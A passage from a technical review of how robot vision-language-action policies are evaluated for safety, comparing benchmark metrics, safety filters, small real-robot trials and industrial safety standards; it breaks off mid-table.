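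Every SafeStage task has a safe solution, so the unsafe successes still need an explanation. An unsafe success does not show that the policy could have completed the task safely. For example, moving a can with a bottle on top takes one pick-and-place movement, but doing it safely takes two, because the bottle has to be moved first. In such tasks, the policies reached the goal in 30.5% of episodes. If moving the bottle is as hard as moving the can and the two attempts are independent, a policy that always did things in the right order would complete only about 9% of the tasks ($0.305^2 \approx 0.093$). The policies succeeded safely in 3.8% of episodes.

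Violations occurred in 92% of these episodes, so in most of them the robot moved the target too early. A policy that tried to move the bottle first and failed would usually produce a safe failure instead.

### Telling the policy about the hazard

In one task, the instruction is "Move the coffee can onto the plate," but a bottle is standing on the can. A policy might move the can first because nothing in the instruction says otherwise. Luo and colleagues tested this with three forms of each instruction. The default form gives only the task. The general form adds a request to work safely. The specific form describes the hazard and the precaution, in this case that the bottle is on the can and has to be moved first.

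| Instruction | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.8% | 23.9% | 20.5% | 45.8% |
| General | 10.1% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 45.3% |
| Specific | 5.9% | 16.1% | 22.5% | 55.5% |

The general request changed almost nothing. The specific one lowered the success rate by about a third, from 33.7% to 22.0%. Total violations rose slightly, so greater compliance does not explain the drop in success.

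In tasks where the robot has to deal with another object first, violations hardly changed (91.8% with the default instruction and 90.8% with the specific one). With a hazard along the route, they rose from 67.9% to 77.9%, and all four policies got worse, possibly because the specific instruction names the object to avoid, and imitation training mostly teaches policies to move towards the objects an instruction names. The instruction is also longer than usual. Adding an equally long sentence about a harmless object elsewhere on the table would show whether length alone increases violations.

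ManiGuard's results suggest that policies can learn to use such sentences. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of three policies, with and without the safety rule in the instruction, on the same demonstrations. The table gives the share of engaged episodes that stayed safe:

| | Close the jar before lifting it: no rule | Rule stated | Handle a stack of objects: no rule | Rule stated |
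|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.7% | 61.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 22.2% | 24.6% |

Stating the rule helped all three policies with the jar, by 11 to 13 points. With the stacks, it helped only SmolVLA, and only slightly. Peng and colleagues suggest that stating a rule works when a policy is capable of the task, but they note that the two kinds of task differ in other ways. At least for the jar, some violations seem to have happened because the instructions did not state the required order of actions.

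### Detecting a hazard without avoiding it

None of these experiments tested whether the policy's network had detected the hazard. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, but it tested a different kind of system, general-purpose multimodal models used as planners. A planner classifies the hazard in a scene and chooses actions such as grasping, cutting or asking a person for help, and a separate control program carries them out.

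In one cutting task, GPT-4o mini identified the hazard to a person in all 100 episodes, but it never asked for help, and every episode ended in an unsafe state. This doesn't prove that the planner put the task ahead of the person, because it could label a hazard "human-related" without knowing which action would remove it. Instructions that emphasised safety made three of the tested models safer at the end of the episode, but they raised safe success for some models and lowered it for others.

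A VLA policy doesn't output which hazards it has detected, so a researcher has to look for that information inside the policy's own network rather than test a different model. According to a summary of the version of VLA-Arena that Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a separate vision-language model located objects correctly in 93.3% of heavily disturbed images, while the policies' success fell by about half. The images evidently still contained the information, but the policies' networks may not have extracted it.

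### Incompetence, disregard and the cost of compliance

Most of the evidence suggests that unsafe behavior comes from incompetence rather than from trading safety for success. In VLA-Arena, success fell and unsafe behavior increased as the scenes became less familiar. In ManiGuard and in SafeStage's tasks with a hazard along the route, failed episodes were more often unsafe than successful ones. Training on scenes with obstacles can help a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained π0 on scenes with a stationary obstacle as well as on scenes without one, its success rate with one obstacle rose from 36% to 90%. But adding safe demonstrations isn't always enough. When Peng and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 40 per task, π0.5's rate of safe success on the cabinet tasks stayed close to zero.

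It remains unproven that VLA policies disregard hazards, in the sense that the network registers a hazard but its commands don't respond to it. Zhang and colleagues conclude from VLA-Arena that models pursue the task at the expense of safety whenever the two conflict. Their cost figures fit this conclusion, but would look the same if the policies had never registered the obstacles. SafeStage provides stronger evidence, because violations continued even when specific instructions told the policies what to do. But those instructions were sentences, which the policies may not have been able to interpret.

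Safety and task success truly conflict only when even a skilled policy would succeed less often by obeying the safety constraint. SafeStage was designed to avoid this conflict by giving every task a safe solution. In LIBERO-Safety, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene solved 87% of the tasks with unfamiliar hands without a collision, so the conflict could explain at most 13 percentage points of the failure rate on those tasks. Moving hazards can also slow the arm down by making it wait, and a long wait can cause a failure by exceeding the benchmark's time limit. This may explain part of the rise in safe failures with Agarwal's filter. Rerunning those episodes with twice the time limit would show which arms were slow and which had stalled.

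### An experiment to separate them

A better test would run each scene twice from the same starting state, once with the hazard and once without it. VLA-Arena's suite with stationary obstacles comes close, since its L0 tasks have no obstacle and its L1 tasks have the same instructions with one in the path. Excluding SmolVLA, a lightweight model that rarely succeeded even at L0, the policies' average success rate fell from 96% to 47% when the obstacle was present, and their average costs rose from zero to between 8 and 56. These policies could do the task without the obstacle, so the obstacle caused the failures, but the comparison doesn't show whether the obstacle changed the arm's path.

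If a hazard's motion is scripted, it is easy to check whether a policy responds to it. The hazard's position depends only on time, so a program can take the arm's recorded path from a run without the hazard and calculate whether it would have hit the hazard. Across episodes, this gives the collision rate of a policy that doesn't respond to the hazard. If that rate is 60% and the collision rate with the hazard present is also 60%, the policy probably isn't avoiding anything. If the rate with the hazard present is 20%, the policy is avoiding most of the collisions. Because these policies can produce slightly different commands from the same image, each scene would need several runs with the hazard and several without it.

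A small classifier would test whether the policy detects the hazard, by predicting the hazard's position and direction from the policy network's internal activity. Park and colleagues have already used a policy's internal activity to predict which object it is about to approach, so something similar may be possible for hazards. The classifier would need testing on new scenes, so that it can't succeed by memorising where hazards usually are. A motion planner would show which tasks have a safe solution within the time limit.

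For scenes that the policy can complete without the hazard, the results would separate the explanations as follows:

| Can the classifier find the hazard? | Does the hazard change the arm's path? | Outcome with the hazard | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Collision | The network doesn't register the hazard |
| Yes | No | Collision | Disregard |
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Poor avoidance |
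| Yes | Yes | Safe failure, but the planner succeeds | Poor recovery after avoiding the hazard |
| Yes | Yes | Safe failure, and no safe solution exists in time | A real cost of compliance |

Even the result labelled disregard might not show that a policy gives up safety for task success. A policy that has only copied demonstrations in empty scenes has had no reason to learn to move differently around a hazard, so it isn't giving up anything when it moves straight ahead. The experiment would be more informative with a policy that has already learned to avoid hazards, such as the π0.5 that Cui and colleagues trained on LIBERO-Safety, which took a curved path only when there was an obstacle to avoid. If such a policy could still detect a hazard but stopped avoiding it once the detour became long enough to threaten the task, that would be good evidence that it gives up safety for success.

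## What the safety scores count

A policy's measured rate of unsafe behavior depends on how the benchmark defines unsafe. These definitions differ so much that the same recorded episode can be a clean success in one benchmark and a failure in another.

In an invented episode, a robot has to put a spoon in a bowl while a mug slides across the table. The robot finishes after 300 steps, or 15 s. At step 80, one gripper finger brushes the mug for two steps with a force of 4 newtons and shifts it 0.5 mm off its path. Later, the gripper works 3 cm from the mug for 160 steps. For simplicity, the gripper and mug are closer than 5 cm only in those 162 steps. The last column shows what the scores would have been if the finger had missed the mug by 1 mm.

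| Measure | With the touch | With a 1 mm miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Success | Success |
| Cumulative cost, contact forbidden | 2 | 0 |
| Cumulative cost, contact and distances under 5 cm forbidden | 164 | 162 |
| Success when the first contact ends the episode | Failure at step 80 | Success |
| Collision, if any contact counts | Yes | No |
| Collision, if only a shift of more than 1 mm counts | No | No |
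| Worst margin for "at least 5 cm apart" | −5.0 cm | −4.9 cm |

The costs leave out VLA-Arena's freeze rule, which would stop the mug at the first violation.

The touch determines the result when the test is contact but has little effect when the test is distance. Ending the episode at the touch also leaves the long near approach out of the record. The worst margin would be the same if the gripper had moved well away after the touch, and a cost of 164 doesn't show that a touch occurred. If the hazard were a person's hand, the eight seconds at 3 cm would probably be more dangerous than the touch, because a hand could close that gap before the arm reacted.

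### A millimetre, a centimetre or a touch

Agarwal took the definition of a collision from the code released with *VLSA*. Under this definition, an episode counts as a collision if the hazard's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm at any step. A shift of 0.4 mm along each axis is enough, although the straight-line distance is only 0.7 mm. For a moving hazard, the program measures displacement from the latest scripted position, so the scripted motion doesn't count.

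This rule can catch indirect disturbances, such as the robot pushing a box into the hazard. It also means that a "collision" need not involve the robot touching the hazard. Agarwal therefore recorded contacts as well. Without the filter, 82.05% of flagged episodes included a recorded contact, but with the multi-link filter only 48.29% did. Counting only episodes with contact lowers every method's collision rate:

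| Mean over six hazard conditions | Displacement over 1 mm | Recorded contact |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 53.85% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.27% | 13.17% |

The multi-link filter prevented 58% of collisions when they were counted by the 1 mm displacement rule and 76% when they were counted by contact. The displacement rule, though it sounds stricter, therefore understates how well the filter keeps the arm off the hazard.

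The remaining disturbances are harder to interpret. Episodes flagged without any contact rose slightly, from 11.8% without the filter to 14.1% with it. In some, the filter may have prevented a direct hit, but the robot still nudged the hazard by pushing another object into it. Others may involve the object in the gripper, which the filter doesn't guard and which a count of contacts between robot and hazard presumably omits. The contact count therefore isn't necessarily the more accurate of the two measures, since a robot that swings a bowl into a glass has caused a collision by any ordinary standard.

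Agarwal also replayed the recorded actions from the scenes with stationary hazards and recounted collisions with a threshold of 10 mm instead of 1 mm. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate by 6.12 percentage points under the 1 mm threshold and 5.12 points under the 10 mm threshold, so most of the benefit did not depend on counting tiny shifts. In the recount, disturbances by the unprotected policy moved the hazard by a median of 147.7 mm, compared with 32.5 mm for those that remained with the larger coverage. There is no 10 mm recount for moving hazards, where it would be more useful.

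Small differences in set-up change the score even on a shared benchmark. *WBAG* (2026) also uses a displacement test on SafeLIBERO, and reports that 83.50% of Goal suite episodes stayed safe with its version of AEGIS. *VLSA* had reported 76.5% for AEGIS on that suite. Some of the gap may arise because the simulator supplied the obstacle's name in the *WBAG* comparison, whereas the original system had to identify the obstacle from an image.

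### Eight limits on ordinary tasks

The hazard in SafeLIBERO is an object deliberately placed in the scene for the robot to avoid. SafeVLA-Bench, which is unrelated to the SafeVLA training method, looks for unsafe behaviour in existing LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks. Fan and colleagues record forces, positions and torques while a policy runs, then compute signal temporal logic margins from the recording. The tasks and their success tests don't change, so success rates remain comparable with published ones.

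There are eight families of constraint. The last column gives the value at which a violation counts as fully severe:

| Constraint | Limit | Basis for the limit | Severe at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 force limits | 400 N |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | The same | 400 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | The same | 400 N |
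| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | Boundary between a touch and a push | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° | Cautious stand-in for spilling | 30° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | Sign of a failing grasp | 5 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | Limit of four joints of the Franka Panda arm | 174 N·m |
| Arm touching itself | None allowed | Shape of the robot | Any contact |

Fan and colleagues fixed these limits before testing any policy, so they could not have chosen them to produce a striking result. But only the force and torque limits come from a standard or a data sheet, and the force standard is about contact with people, who do not appear in the scenes. The 200 N limit is used as a proxy for the gripper hitting an object too hard, and it is the same for a cupboard as for a wine glass.

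A set of rules selects between three and seven constraints for each task, because not every limit suits every task. For example, putting a wine bottle in a rack requires tilting it by about 60°, so the tilt limit would flag every success. If a constraint is unsuitable for one part of a two-part task, the rules drop it for the whole episode, which can hide violations in the other part. No policy exceeded the torque limit or the slip limit in any simulated episode, so those two of the eight constraint families contributed no violations.

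### From a violation to a severity score

An episode is safe if its worst margin $\rho$ is zero or more. The unsafe-success rate is the share of all episodes that reach the goal and break at least one applicable limit. It doesn't show how deep a violation was, so Fan and colleagues add a Violation Severity Index (VSI). For episode $e$ and constraint $\phi$, with limit $\tau_\phi$ and severe value $s_\phi$, the depth of the violation is

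$$d_{e,\phi} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,-\rho_{e,\phi})}{|s_\phi - \tau_\phi|}\right)$$

The episode's score is its largest $d_{e,\phi}$, and the VSI is the average score over all episodes, where safe episodes score 0. A peak force of 201 N gives a margin of −1 N and a depth of 1/200, or 0.005. The depth is 0.5 at 300 N and 1 at 400 N or more.

Suppose in one episode the gripper hits a shelf with 240 N and pushes a cup 8 mm. The force has a depth of 0.2 and the push a depth of 0.6, so the episode scores 0.6. If the other nine episodes in a batch of ten are safe, the VSI is 0.06.

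This puts newtons and millimetres on one scale, but the conversion between them is a convention. It rates the 8 mm push as three times as severe as the 240 N blow, and an arm brushing against itself as just as severe as the hardest impact. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that equal scores don't mean equal harm. The index also ignores duration, and none of the eight constraints measures distance. If the mug in the invented episode had been standing still, the episode would have scored a perfect 0, because 4 N and 0.5 mm are far below the limits and the eight seconds at 3 cm don't count.

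### What the limits reveal

On LIBERO, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% left 18 to 28% of episodes unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, between 38 and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. Five of the nine policies tested there show how much the ranking depends on the column. (Safe success is the success rate minus the unsafe-success rate.)

| RoboCasa-365 | Success | Safe episodes | Safe success | Unsafe success | Unsafe share of successes | VSI |
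|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 20.1% | 12.3% | 38% | 0.318 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 22.5% | 19.8% | 47% | 0.195 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 56% | 0.268 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 41% | 0.222 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 44.2% | 37.7% | 46% | 0.233 |

π0 has the fewest unsafe successes of all nine policies and the highest VSI. It has few unsafe successes partly because it has few successes. Over all its episodes, it was unsafe more often than π0.5, and its violations were deeper: dividing the VSI by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average depth of 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5. Anyone who read only the unsafe-success column would choose the wrong one.

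The absolute percentages deserve less trust than the existence of a gap. Changing the force limit alone, on the same recordings, changes the average share of successes that were unsafe by a large factor:

| Force limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

Fan and colleagues argue that the ranking of policies is more stable than the percentages. Across six moderate changes to the limits, the rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.84, or 0.75 counting only cases where the change affected any score. The claim is fair as an average, but with the 500 N limit, the policy originally ranked safest either tied for first or lost first place in all five task suites.

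The scores also count brief peaks in contact force. In half of the LIBERO episodes that broke the force limit, the force never stayed above it for more than one step, and the height of such a peak depends partly on how the physics engine handles impacts. Requiring a force violation to last at least two steps removes 64% of them on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The same fifteen LIBERO policies are then unsafe in 10 to 22% of episodes, and 26 to 46% of RoboCasa-365 successes are unsafe. This recount checks the simulator's effect on the scores. It is not a better definition of safety, because a real blow can break a glass in less than a twentieth of a second.

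The task itself may also cause some of the violations. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a limit. Either the task can't be done gently or no policy has learned how, and the scores don't show which.

### Training on the score

Fan and colleagues also used their labels for preference tuning. They ran π0.5 1,600 times on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and formed 607 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair began from the same state and succeeded, but only one was safe. Training then made the policy more likely to act as it had in the safe episode.

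On 200 test episodes with new starting states, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, though individual runs ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%, and the VSI fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Imitating a selection of the safe successes made only 86.0 to 86.5% of episodes safe, so the comparison within each pair seems to have helped.

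The policy learned a narrow kind of safe behaviour. Almost all the unsafe successes in the training data were unsafe because the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm, and two of the ten tasks accounted for 24 of the original policy's 29 unsafe successes in the test. The same program labelled the training data and scored the test. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn something from the labels, but it provides little evidence about how the policy would behave around a moving hazard or a person's hand.

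SafeVLA-Bench would need changes before it could score either. It measures how far a bystander object moves from its starting position, so a hazard sliding at 50 mm/s would break the 5 mm limit after 0.1 s even if the robot did nothing. Measuring from the object's scripted position, as Agarwal did, solves this in simulation. A person has no scripted position, so a test with people would need limits on distance, speed and contact instead.

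### Charging for the near approach

ForesightSafety-VLA does count the time that the invented gripper spent near the mug. Lyu and colleagues built 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot surfaces, table edges and a second robot arm. Each constraint $k$ has a margin $q_k$, which is negative in a violation, and a soft threshold $\epsilon_k$ above zero. Between the two is a warning zone. The cost of an episode is

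$$CC = \sum_t \sum_k w_k\, g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big)$$

where $w_k$ is a weight and $g_k$ a function that increases with depth. Unlike VLA-Arena's cost, which adds 1 for each step in which a forbidden event occurs, this one starts before the violation and grows as the robot gets closer. A separate measure, risk exposure time, counts the steps spent in the warning zone or in violation.

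Suppose the warning zone around the mug begins at 5 cm, and the cost per step rises evenly from 0 at that distance to 1 at contact. The two steps of touching add 2 to the total cost, and the 160 steps at 3 cm add 0.4 each, or 64. The total is 66, an average of 0.22 per step over the 300-step episode. The exposure time is 162 steps, or 54% of the episode. Similarly, in a real episode from the benchmark, a robot lifted a pot successfully and crossed a forbidden boundary only briefly, but it spent about 62% of the time in a warning zone or in violation.

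Lyu and colleagues report the four outcomes next to an average normalised cost:

| | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

The more capable policies were safer in every column that measures safety. On RoboCasa-365, by contrast, success and safety were almost unrelated among the five policies that Fan and colleagues ran from the same starting states. The two benchmarks differ in policies, tasks and limits, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to generalise from either benchmark. The cost is hard to apply to another benchmark because Lyu and colleagues define the weights, the soft thresholds and $g_k$ only in general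 terms, and a wider warning zone would raise every policy's cost without any change in behaviour.

### Measuring damage instead of contact

A touch of 4 N is harmless to a mug and may not be to a soap bubble. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, start from the object. Each object, and the robot, begins with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what it can bear. For forces, the loss at each step is

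$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0\big)$$

$F_\parallel$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object accelerates, as in a blow, and $F_\perp$ is the rest, as in a squeeze. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe which of the two forces the object tolerates worse. $E$ is the load the object can take without harm, and $\Lambda$ determines how fast damage builds up beyond that. An episode is a safe completion if the task succeeds and every object's health stays above 95.

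For a glass with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $E = 30$ N and $\Lambda = 0.1$ per newton (invented values), a blow of 100 N lasting one step takes away 7 points and makes the episode unsafe. A wooden block with $E = 300$ N would lose no points from the same blow. Both blows would be within SafeVLA-Bench's 200 N force limit. This realism requires somebody to set the values for each object by hand, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting damage is only an approximation. The model covers objects and robots but not people, and it counts no damage for a near approach, however long it lasts.

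They tested NVIDIA's GR00T without training it for their tasks:

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85.0 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |

In the last row, every success was safe, so an unsafe-success rate would be zero. But the average health was below 30, so the damage must have happened in the four-fifths of episodes that failed.

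### One headline number or several

People will rank policies by a single number even if a benchmark doesn't recommend one, and safe success is the best candidate. A policy can't raise it by standing still or by hitting things on the way to the goal. It needs no weights and is easy to understand. Lyu and colleagues refine it by multiplying each safe success by $e^{-CC/T}$, where $T$ is the episode's length. If the finger in the invented example had missed the mug, that episode would count as 0.80 of a success. They sensibly treat this score as a secondary summary, because the size of the discount is arbitrary.

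Safe success scores every failure as zero, however dangerous it is. Two policies that each succeed safely in half their episodes get the same score, even if one fails by stopping short and the other by striking somebody's hand. Unsafe failures were common in Fan and colleagues' main tests, where 58% of failed episodes broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

A high success rate can also outweigh poor safety in the safe success score. On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was first of nine by safe success but sixth by the share of safe episodes. It might still be a reasonable choice for a robot that works alone in a locked kitchen, but someone who will stand next to the robot should care more that half of its episodes broke a limit.

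Reporting frequency alone has the opposite weakness, because a policy that does nothing looks perfect. Fan and colleagues checked for this and found no safe failures in which the robot never touched anything in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite. In the other 11, the share of such failures was at most 7.2%. Complete inaction therefore doesn't explain their safety rates, but arms that touch the target and then stall still might. With Agarwal's filter, safe failures around stationary hazards rose from 1.50% to 21.94% of episodes, and a collision rate would show the improvement in safety but not this rise.

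Reporting all four outcomes solves most of this with three more numbers, and safe success can still be the headline figure. Severity should have its own column, preferably in physical units such as peak force or the hazard's largest displacement, because readers can apply their own limits to those and can't recover them from an index. For moving hazards, papers should also report the closest distance and the speed at that moment, because otherwise an arm that misses a hand by a millimetre gets the same perfect score as one that lets it pass at a safe distance.

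## What has been shown on physical robots

Most of the scores so far come from simulation, but several groups have also run their policies and filters on real arms. In at least three of these studies, the hazard moved. The trials are small, as is usual in the field. Arkhangelskiy (2026) notes in *PhAIL* that real-robot tests of VLA policies use at most 25 episodes per condition, almost always without confidence intervals.

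### A bottle carried past the arm

Agarwal tested the multi-link filter with π0.5 on an SO-101, a small, low-cost arm, in four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup. Each task had four episodes. During the episodes, someone carried a bottle or a box across the arm's path, but Agarwal doesn't report how fast.

| Episodes out of 16 | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm touched the hazard | 11 | 3 |
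| Robot completed the task | 13 | 11 |
| Both completed and untouched (derived) | 2 to 5 | 8 to 11 |

Agarwal doesn't give the number of safe successes, but the other two rows limit it. With the filter, 13 episodes had no touch and 11 reached the goal, so at least 8 did both. Without it, only 5 episodes had no touch, so at most 5 did both. The filter therefore added at least three safe successes, even though the robot reached the goal in two fewer episodes.

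The person's hand was close to a moving arm, but the trial didn't test whether the robot would avoid a hand. The filter keeps the robot out of an ellipsoid fitted to the bottle or box, and that ellipsoid presumably doesn't include the fingers holding the object.

### How much sixteen episodes can show

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large if the filter had no effect. The arm touched the hazard in 14 of the 32 episodes. If the filter made no difference, those 14 would fall at random into the two groups of 16, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them had the filter on would be

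$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{16}{k}\binom{16}{14-k}}{\binom{32}{14}}$$

Adding up the cases from $k=0$ to $k=3$ gives 0.0057. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to about 0.01, which would normally count as good evidence.

But the test assumes that the episodes are independent, and four repeats of one task probably aren't. If the bottle's route in one task happens to suit the filter, all four repeats will look good for the same reason. In the simulated tests, Agarwal dealt with this by averaging the results within each scene and comparing the averages. The same method would leave four samples here, one per task. Even if the filter did better in all four, the two-sided p-value would be $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, so this trial could not reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Agarwal ran no significance test on it because it had so few episodes and a person carried the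 hazard. Someone who knows that the filter is on may also carry the bottle slightly differently without meaning to.

The filter probably works on this arm, since the result resembles the simulated one. The share of episodes with contact fell from 69% to 19% on the real arm and from 54% to 13% in simulation. The size of the reduction on the real arm is much less certain. Even if the episodes are independent, contact in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 46%. The drop from 13 completed tasks to 11 could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.7$), but the data are also compatible with a fall in the completion rate of up to 40 percentage points.

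### Moving obstacles on larger arms

*VLA-Stem* tested its protective layer on a UR7e, an industrial collaborative arm, in two tasks, stowing objects and stacking them. Each task had 15 trials without obstacles, 15 with stationary obstacles and 15 with moving ones. The layer is a small network trained only in simulation, and it ran on the arm without further training.

Across four combinations of task and obstacle type, collision rates fell from 73–100% to 20–40%, and safe success rose from 0–20% to 47–60%. These ranges imply at least 48 collisions in 60 trials before and at most 21 in 60 after, a difference too large to put down to chance. The evidence for moving obstacles alone is weaker. The smallest fall the ranges allow, from 11 collisions in 15 trials to 6 in 15, would have a p-value of about 0.14.

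The paper doesn't state who or what moved the obstacles, or how fast they moved. Because the obstacles had printed markers, the trial didn't test whether the system could find an unmarked mug or hand.

*VLPSA* demonstrates its filter on a Franka FR3 arm putting a banana in a bowl, controlled by a π0.5 policy that was trained without obstacles. The filter computes a map of safe space 40 times a second and corrects the policy's commands 150 times a second. It also protects the banana from collisions once the robot holds it. The demonstrations include moving obstacles, but the paper warns that avoiding a fast one can require the arm to exceed its speed limits, even if the filter has the obstacle's exact position.

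### Trials without a moving hazard

The LIBERO-Safety paper by Cui and colleagues includes one real-world example, in which a robot has to put a blue bowl on a white plate with a fragile bottle in the way. With π0 alone, the arm knocked the bottle over. With a safety filter, it went around the bottle and finished the task. Cui and colleagues don't report the number of episodes, so the example shows that the filter can work but not how often.

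The filter differs from those described earlier because it corrects a whole action chunk at once:

$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\; \sum_k \lVert u_k - u_k^{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert u_k - u_{k-1} \rVert^2 + \rho \sum_k \xi_k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0$$

The first sum keeps the commands $u_k$ close to the policy's own, and the second penalises abrupt changes between them, because correcting each command separately can make the arm jitter. $h_k$ is the distance to the obstacle minus the required minimum. With $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, an arm 100 mm outside the limit may come at most 20 mm closer in the next step. The slack $\xi_k$ lets the program break this rule for a penalty. The filter runs once per chunk, so it can't respond if the bottle starts to move halfway through, which removes one of the main advantages of checking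 commands at run time.

Other trials suggest that the arm's difficulty in finishing a task after a detour also occurs outside simulation. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), an obstacle was placed on the shortest path of a Franka arm running either π0.5 or GR00T N1.5. The filter kept the arm safe with every policy, but success recovered only when the policy had trained on a broader range of demonstrations. The AEGIS filter was also tested on a Franka, in two tasks with two levels of obstacles each. *VLSA* likewise recommends training data that cover the positions a filter pushes the arm into. *SafeDojo*, which builds avoidance into the policy itself, reports 76% success and 70% safe success over five real tasks, but advises caution because the number of trials was modest.

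Fan and colleagues looked for unsafe successes without adding any hazard. They ran SmolVLA on an SO-101 arm 40 times across four tasks, each of which involved putting a package in a box, and one of the researchers labelled every episode from video. The robot succeeded 26 times. In 4 of those successes, the package slipped or fell before the robot meant to release it, and in one of them the robot also moved another object. Unsafe successes therefore occur on real arms, but 4 in 26 is compatible with a true share of successes from 4% to 35%.

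VLA-Arena provides the least clear evidence. According to a summary of the ICML 2026 version by Zhang and colleagues, success fell from 60% at the easiest level to 3.3% at the hardest, violations rose from 0 in 10 to 4 in 10, and trials on real Franka arms largely reproduced these results. Whether the figures come from the real arms or the simulator is unclear. A success rate of 3.3% can't come from ten episodes, so the success and violation rates must have different denominators. The rise in violations has a p-value of about 0.09. The paper's conference abstract doesn't mention the robot trials.

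| | Did the hazard move? | Who moved it, and how fast | Was a person at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | Yes | A person, by hand; speed not reported | A hand was near a small arm |
| *VLA-Stem* | In half the obstacle trials | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cui and colleagues | No | – | No person described |
| Fan and colleagues | No added hazard | – | No person described |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated in the summary | Not stated | Not stated |

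None of the five tested whether a VLA policy keeps clear of a person. Svarny and colleagues had a person reach into the robot's workspace, but their arm did not run a VLA policy.

### What simulation leaves out

Contact forces are among the least reliable quantities in a simulator. Fan and colleagues point out that MuJoCo, the physics engine behind LIBERO, computes contact once per step, which smooths out brief impacts and makes their measured strength depend partly on the software. On real arms, contact forces are hard to measure. The SO-101 has no force or torque sensors, so the pilot couldn't check any of the force limits. Even an arm with such sensors can't detect a collision between two other objects, such as a box it has pushed into a glass.

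Real cameras are also less accurate than the clean simulated depth that the benchmarks give the filter, because real images have motion blur, reflections and changing light. In Agarwal's simulations, the filter kept 73% of its benefit when its ellipsoid was misplaced by 50 mm, but only 28% when the hazard moved 50 mm and the ellipsoid stayed where it was.

Delay is easy to miss in simulation because the hazard usually stays still while the policy computes. For the real arm, Agarwal shortened π0.5's computing time from 343 to 177 ms by removing unused inputs and halving the number of steps it takes to generate a chunk. If the arm waits for each result, it still pauses for 177 ms between chunks, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.28 m in that time. In simulation with the filter on, these changes lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

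In Agarwal's trial, the person who carried the bottle past the arm could react to the robot, unlike a scripted hand. This makes the trial more realistic in this respect than the simulated benchmarks, but also impossible to repeat exactly.

Some of these gaps make the simulated test too easy and others make it too hard, so no simple correction turns a simulated collision rate into a real one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* that researchers have not widely adopted simulation benchmarks as reliable substitutes for real-world tests.

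### What a certified protective function needs

None of these trials addresses the requirements that a function protecting people from a robot has to meet in a factory. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades such functions by performance level, from a to e. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d by default, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. It also required a design in which no single fault removes the protection.

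The function must also bring the robot to a defined safe state. IEC 60204-1, a standard for electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop: cutting power at once, braking under control and then cutting power, and braking under control with power left on. The designer has to choose one and know how long it takes in the worst case.

Agarwal's filter is a research prototype and makes no claim to meet these rules, but comparing it with them shows what is missing:

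| Requirement | The filter on the SO-101 |
|---|---|
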